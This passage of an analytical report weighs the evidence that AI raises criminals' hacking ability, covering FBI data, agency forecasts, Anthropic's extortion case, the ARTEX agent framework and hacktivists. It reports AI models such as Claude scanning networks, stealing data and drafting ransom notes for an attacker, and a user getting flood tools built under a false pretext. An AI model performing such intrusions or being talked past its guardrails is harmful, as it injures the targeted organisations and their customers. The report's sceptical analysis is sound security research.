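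For the same reason, the 16 ransomware complaints don't show that ransomware groups avoid AI. A company whose files have been locked sees the damage and the ransom note, but not how the attackers wrote their code or moved through its network. Investigators might learn this from the attackers' computers. Losses for the 16 complaints came to $0, but the FBI warns that its ransomware loss figures are too low in general. They leave out lost business and repairs, and some victims report no loss or go directly to an FBI field office.

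Victims of investment fraud lost more than $8 billion in total, and complaints that mention AI account for $632 million of that. The FBI says this demonstrates that many victims don't realise how far AI may be involved. The figures can't support that conclusion, because the gap would be the same if none of the remaining fraud had involved AI, although some of it probably did.

Victims are better witnesses when they have seen or heard the fake themselves. They reported losing more than $5 million to "distress" scams, in which a caller imitates a family member in trouble. A mother who later reaches her son knows that the call was fake, though she may not know whether software or a human mimic produced the voice. Employers described video interviews in which an applicant's lips didn't match the words. The FBI says such applicants generally appear to want access to private computer networks,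 which they would get by deceiving a recruiter rather than by having an AI model break in.

Even when victims correctly report that a criminal used AI, their complaints don't show what the criminal could have done without it, because victims rarely know anything about the criminal's skills.

### The intelligence agencies' forecast

The most urgent official warning of 2026 came from cyber security and intelligence agencies rather than the police. On 22 June, the heads of six agencies in the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand signed the Five Eyes cyber security agencies' *The AI shift in cyber risk* (2026). The FBI did not sign it.

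They wrote that AI already "lowers barriers for malicious actors" and shortens the time between the discovery of a software flaw and its use in an attack. They also expected that, within months, the most advanced models would exceed the industry's expectations and transform both attack and defence.

The agencies published no evidence for this forecast. They may know more than they can say, but CyberScoop's *Intel agencies* notes that they don't specifically cite secret sources or methods. The same article reports that they expect hacking abilities like those of the leading restricted models to become publicly available within the year, but the statement itself doesn't name any models or predict when the public will get them.

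CyberScoop supports the short timeline by pointing out that open models had been running about six to eight months behind those of the largest AI companies. Abilities that a company restricts today may therefore soon be available in a model that anyone can download, so criminals could plausibly get more capable models. How much they can do with them also depends on their victims' defences, for which the agencies recommend familiar measures such as installing security updates faster, replacing unsupported systems and limiting who has access to critical ones.

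## Reports of intrusions carried out with AI

Reports of actual break-ins can show more than forum posts and complaints, which are limited to what criminals choose to write about and what victims notice. An AI company can read what an attacker asked its model to do, and security researchers sometimes find an attacker's files on a badly protected server. These records can show which parts of an attack the AI carried out, and occasionally how much the person directing it knew.

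### The extortion case of August 2025

In August 2025 Anthropic reported that a criminal had used its coding tool, Claude Code, to steal data from at least 17 organisations, including healthcare providers, emergency services, government bodies and religious institutions. The attacker threatened to publish the data instead of locking the victims' files, and sometimes demanded more than $500,000.

Claude scanned for vulnerable systems, collected passwords, helped the attacker get further into the networks and decided which data to take. It then went through the stolen financial records to work out how much to demand, and wrote the ransom notes. The attacker directed the sessions and had given Claude a file of standing instructions, with detailed methods and priorities for choosing targets.

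That file suggests the attacker already knew how such intrusions work. Anthropic presented the case as one person doing what would once have taken a team, which is a gain in scale. The company didn't establish what the attacker could do before using Claude, and an experienced hacker working much faster than usual would explain the 17 victims.

The same Anthropic report describes a case in which AI more plausibly gave a criminal an ability he lacked. A seller in Britain was offering ransomware for $400 to $1,200, and Anthropic judged from his use of Claude that he couldn't have written or repaired the difficult parts himself. But selling ransomware is not the same as completing an attack, and his customers could already rent ransomware from others.

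Outsiders can't check either account, because only Anthropic has the conversations. The company's motives are mixed. Publishing the extortion case advertises its model's abilities and its own vigilance, but it also meant admitting that its guardrails failed to stop Claude being used against 17 organisations.

Anthropic has also published figures on a full year of misuse, relayed in an alert from the association FRPA. About 6.5% of the attackers used AI to help them move around inside a network they had already entered. Anthropic rated 33% of attackers as medium risk or higher in the first six months and 56% in the next six. The figures cover only the people Anthropic caught, and the risk ratings are its own, so a change in what it looks for could also have contributed to the increase. The figures also don't show how skilled the attackers were before they used AI.

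### The FortiGate campaign

Amazon's security researchers had better evidence of an attacker's skill. Between 11 January and 18 February 2026, they observed a campaign against FortiGate firewalls, which sit between an organisation's network and the internet. The attacker got into more than 600 of them in over 55 countries without exploiting any software flaw. The firewalls' management pages were open to the internet and protected only by weak passwords.

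Amazon concluded that the attacker had limited technical ability and made up for it with several commercial AI tools, which helped to write programs, plan the attacks and produce commands. In some organisations the attacker took over the system that manages every user's account, a stage where a novice would normally get stuck. But the attacker mostly failed at anything beyond the simplest attack routes, and moved on when a network was well defended.

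Of the cases here, this one comes closest to a criminal gaining capability from AI. However, Amazon inferred the attacker's lack of skill partly from clumsy, AI-written code, which a competent but lazy attacker might also have used. The repeated failures make a real lack of skill more likely. The attacker could also have bought access to company networks from a broker, though someone would still have had to do the work inside them.

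*Threat Actor Leverages AI to Breach FortiGate Devices*, by Arete, a company that helps victims respond to attacks, gives a more cautious reading of the campaign. It describes AI as a way to work more efficiently at scale and "not a replacement for technical exploitative skills". That description fits the attacker's failures better than the successes, because weak passwords are so common that someone who can only break into badly protected networks can still break into hundreds of them.

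Reports on other attackers mostly describe faster work. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) says that attackers made "productivity gains" in researching targets, deceiving people and developing malware in the last quarter of 2025. *Flash Report*, from the threat-intelligence company ZeroFox, covers a ransomware toolkit discovered in June 2026. The toolkit's unknown developer had used commercial AI to build and test ways of avoiding security software, but ZeroFox judged that the operation "remained human-driven".

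### ARTEX and the South Korean banks

ARTEX is a tool for penetration testing, in which organisations have their own systems attacked to find weaknesses. It has no AI model of its own, so the user connects it to one such as Claude or DeepSeek and states a goal in ordinary language. A team of AI agents then divides up the work. A Chinese security engineer released ARTEX in July 2026 for authorised testing and withdrew it on 8 October after attackers had misused it, but copies remained in circulation.

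The Cambridge researchers stopped collecting forum threads on 10 July, so their finding that AI had not disrupted the cybercrime business doesn't cover ARTEX.

*Unknown Threat Actor Uses AI-Driven ARTEX to Target South Korean Finance* (2026), by the security company CrowdStrike, describes a campaign that ran from late September to early October. CrowdStrike believes with moderate confidence that the attacker was a Chinese speaker who wanted money. According to AsiaOne's *CrowdStrike says China-based suspect used AI tools in South Korean bank hacks* (2026), at least nine banks were reported as targets. Shinhan Bank lost personal data on about 25,000 customers, and KB Kookmin Bank lost data on 119. According to Coker's *Chinese Hacker Deployed AI in Campaign Against South Korean Banks* (2026), Yegaram Savings Bank reported a breach affecting 40,000 people.

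The attacker used ARTEX mainly to find weaknesses and break into particular services. CrowdStrike learned this from session histories and settings that the attacker had left in folders anyone on the internet could open.

These files give mixed evidence of the attacker's skill. Leaving them exposed was careless, and the attacker asked Claude where people sell stolen Korean data, which an established trader would presumably have known. But the attacker also had Claude write a résumé for a security researcher, which may mean some training in the field or only a wish to appear trained. A Chinese-language file contained instructions for the model on how to conduct the tests, though someone else could have written it.

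CrowdStrike itself doesn't call the attacker a novice. Coker quotes it as saying that the attacker used AI "alongside traditional offensive capabilities" and that such tools let one criminal carry out several intrusions in a short time. The case therefore shows that an apparent criminal, possibly working alone, could steal data from several banks with an AI agent's help, but not that the same person would have failed without it.

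Another ARTEX user's prior skill is much clearer. Vapor Panda, a Chinese state-linked espionage group that CrowdStrike has followed since 2021, used the tool against more than 200 organisations from 17 October, according to The Hacker News' *Chinese Hackers Use AI-Powered ARTEX to Target Over 200 Organizations Worldwide* (2026). The targets included foreign ministries, telecommunications companies, and American defence and semiconductor firms. CrowdStrike confirmed that the group had broken into nine of the organisations.

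Nine confirmed break-ins out of 200 targets is a success rate of less than 5%, although there may be others that CrowdStrike couldn't confirm. As with the fraudster who keeps up 200 conversations, a low success rate matters less when each attempt takes little labour. A human operator still supervised the agents and told them what to do at important points. CrowdStrike's *VAPOR PANDA Uses AI-Driven ARTEX to Grow Global Espionage Campaign* (2026) presents the operation as an expansion, and The Hacker News quotes the company as saying that ARTEX let a small team pursue more targets than it could have handled manually. The group was already breaking into governments, and ARTEX increased the scale of its operations.

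### The FBI's alerts of November and December 2026

In 2024 the FBI's public warnings about criminals' use of AI concentrated on fraud. On 13 November 2026 the bureau issued an alert about intrusions, *Threat Overview of ARTEX Autonomous Penetration Testing Framework*. The FBI said that various attackers had used ARTEX since at least August against organisations around the world, in sectors including finance, government, defence, energy, healthcare and law.

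In some ARTEX attacks, the intruders took less than three hours from first targeting a victim to gaining privileged access, meaning wide control over its systems. The FBI doesn't say how many intrusions went that fast or how long a skilled team would have needed for the same victims, so the figure can't show how much of the speed came from AI.

The FBI also says that ARTEX enables people "with minimal technical expertise" to run complex attacks on several targets at once. This is the most direct official claim of a capability gain, but the FBI describes no attacker with so little expertise. Its two main examples are the South Korean campaign, where the attacker's skill is unclear, and an attack involving customers of the data-backup service ConnectWise Cloud Backup, where the FBI identifies no culprit.

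The FBI also seems to have scaled back its second example. In one version of the alert, it says the attack "enabled access" to more than 2,250 further customer accounts. In the text that Salina Post's *FBI warning* (2026) reprinted on 19 November, it refers to "attempted sign-ins" to those accounts. The second wording, which doesn't claim that the sign-ins succeeded, is probably a correction.

Nobody can estimate the number of attackers from the number of installations, because some installations belong to researchers and legitimate security testers. The FBI cites more than 1,600 ARTEX control panels visible on the internet in early November. A later count, reported in ThreatRoundup's *FBI* (2026), found 8,427 between June and late November. Nine-tenths of these first appeared after the developer had withdrawn the tool, so the withdrawal did not stop its spread.

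The second notice, the FBI's *Cyber Actors Use Super Intelligence to Automate Attacks Against US Government* (2026), followed on 5 December. It calls ARTEX one example of "a broader shift toward SI-driven, largely automated cyberattacks". SI stands for "super intelligence", which the FBI uses to mean AI, not a machine cleverer than any human. Skinner explains in *FBI issues new warning over AI cyberattacks targeting U.S. government* (2026) that the FBI uses the term because of an executive order from the Trump administration.

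According to the FBI, the campaigns had been running since at least October and had targeted several critical infrastructure sectors, including government and law enforcement. The FBI bases its description on reports it received and its own investigations, so it is better evidence than Europol's forecast about AI agents. The agents mostly use familiar methods: they search for exposed systems, examine login pages and try passwords on many accounts. They do this faster than people, and exploit several small configuration mistakes in combination until they gain control.

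The FBI does not name any attackers or victims, announce any arrests, or say how many incidents there were. The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency said the same week that it had responded to "numerous" attacks involving automated AI tools, but Skinner reports no total from that agency.

The notice doesn't show whether the attackers were criminals, let alone unskilled ones. Greig's *FBI flash alert says Artex tool automating cyberattacks at 'machine speed'* (2026) describes both cybercriminals and states as ARTEX users. Vapor Panda's campaign began in October and hit several governments, so it could be one of the campaigns the FBI is referring to, although the FBI doesn't make the connection.

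Even a "largely automated" attack may need a capable person. ThreatRoundup reports that people still choose the targets and supervise the agents. A beginner could supervise agents that only need a goal typed in, but experience still matters when someone has to step in and redirect them, as in Vapor Panda's campaign.

### Attempts to measure the whole

In October 2026, CBS News' *AI linked to 84% of ransomware attacks, new report finds* cited the 2026 Ransomware Risk Report. Earlier reports under that title came from Semperis, a security company. The 84% is the share of surveyed ransomware victims who said that criminals had used AI against them. It is based on victims' accounts and not, as the headline implies, on an examination of a sample of attacks.

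Victims are poorly placed to know whether an attacker used AI. In the FBI's complaint data for 2025, only 0.4% of ransomware complaints were related to AI. Attackers may have used AI more in 2026, but much of the gap between the FBI figure and the survey figure probably comes from how the data were collected. A survey asks every victim about AI directly, while someone filing a complaint may never think to mention it. Neither figure measures how often ransomware groups use AI.

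Another 44% of the surveyed victims said that attackers had exploited the victims' own AI systems. In these cases AI was the target, and the attackers may not have used AI tools themselves.

Muncaster reports in *Infosecurity Europe* (2026) that posts mentioning AI crime tools rose from 38 in December to 1,486 in February across the underground channels and forums searched by Cynthia Kaiser's team at the security company Halcyon. Kaiser, a former FBI official, expects more low-skilled attackers. But given the record of WormGPT and FraudGPT, a rise in posts about such products is weak evidence that they work, and even weaker evidence that beginners are using them to break into networks.

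The European Union's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, described something closer to a gain in scale. According to Euronews' *AI is industrialising cyberattacks and shrinking the time for exploitation* (2026), ENISA's November assessment was that AI is industrialising attacks and leaving less time before attackers exploit a flaw. ENISA also thinks AI creates opportunities for better defence.

Counts of software flaws measure something more concrete, but percentages can mislead. If researchers record 50,000 flaws one year and, with AI's help, 100,000 the next, and attackers exploit 1% in both years, the number of exploited flaws doubles from 500 to 1,000.

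In this example, the share of flaws that attackers exploit stays the same, but the number doubles from 500 to 1,000. If AI had found only obscure flaws of no use to anyone, the share would have fallen. It could still rise later, because attackers would have had little time to exploit the most recent discoveries.

Even so, a doubling in exploited flaws wouldn't show who exploited them or whether they used AI. Defenders find and publish many flaws, which gives ordinary attackers more to exploit. One exploited flaw can lead to a single break-in or to thousands, so twice as many exploited flaws wouldn't necessarily mean twice as many victims.

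### Hacktivists

There is little evidence about hacktivists' use of AI. NoName057(16), a pro-Russian network that floods European websites with traffic, shows how much unskilled people could do without it. When police disrupted the network in July 2025, Europol estimated that it had about 4,000 supporters and several hundred servers of its own. Organisers gave followers ready-made software and encouraged them with cryptocurrency payments, leaderboards and badges. Europol did not attribute any of this to AI.

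A follower with no technical knowledge could join an attack on a government website by running a program. This increased what such a person could do, but the increase came from conventional software and good organisation. An AI model could help the few people who write the program, or produce propaganda to recruit more followers, but it would add little for the thousands who only have to run the program.

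*Keep going bro, you've got this*, by Talos, the research arm of the network company Cisco, describes someone who used AI to build tools for flooding websites with traffic. The user at first claimed to be testing defences for a home network. The case shows that AI can help with a method hacktivists favour, but Talos gives no political motive, so it isn't evidence that hacktivists are using AI this way.

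The nearest documented case involves CyberAv3ngers, which presents itself as a hacktivist group but is linked by the US government to Iran's Revolutionary Guard. OpenAI reported in October 2024 that people connected with the group had used ChatGPT to research industrial control equipment and for help with code. OpenAI judged that they had gained only limited, incremental abilities, which they could have got from public tools without AI. The finding concerns much older models, and a state-backed group is a poor guide to what volunteers can do.

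CrowdStrike and the FBI do not attribute any of the ARTEX campaigns they describe to hacktivists. The tool might suit politically motivated attackers, since it costs little to run and they would not need to sell what they stole. Hacktivists usually publicise their attacks, so a successful break-in would probably become known. It would be much harder to discover whether AI had helped them, unless they said so or left their files where researchers could find them.
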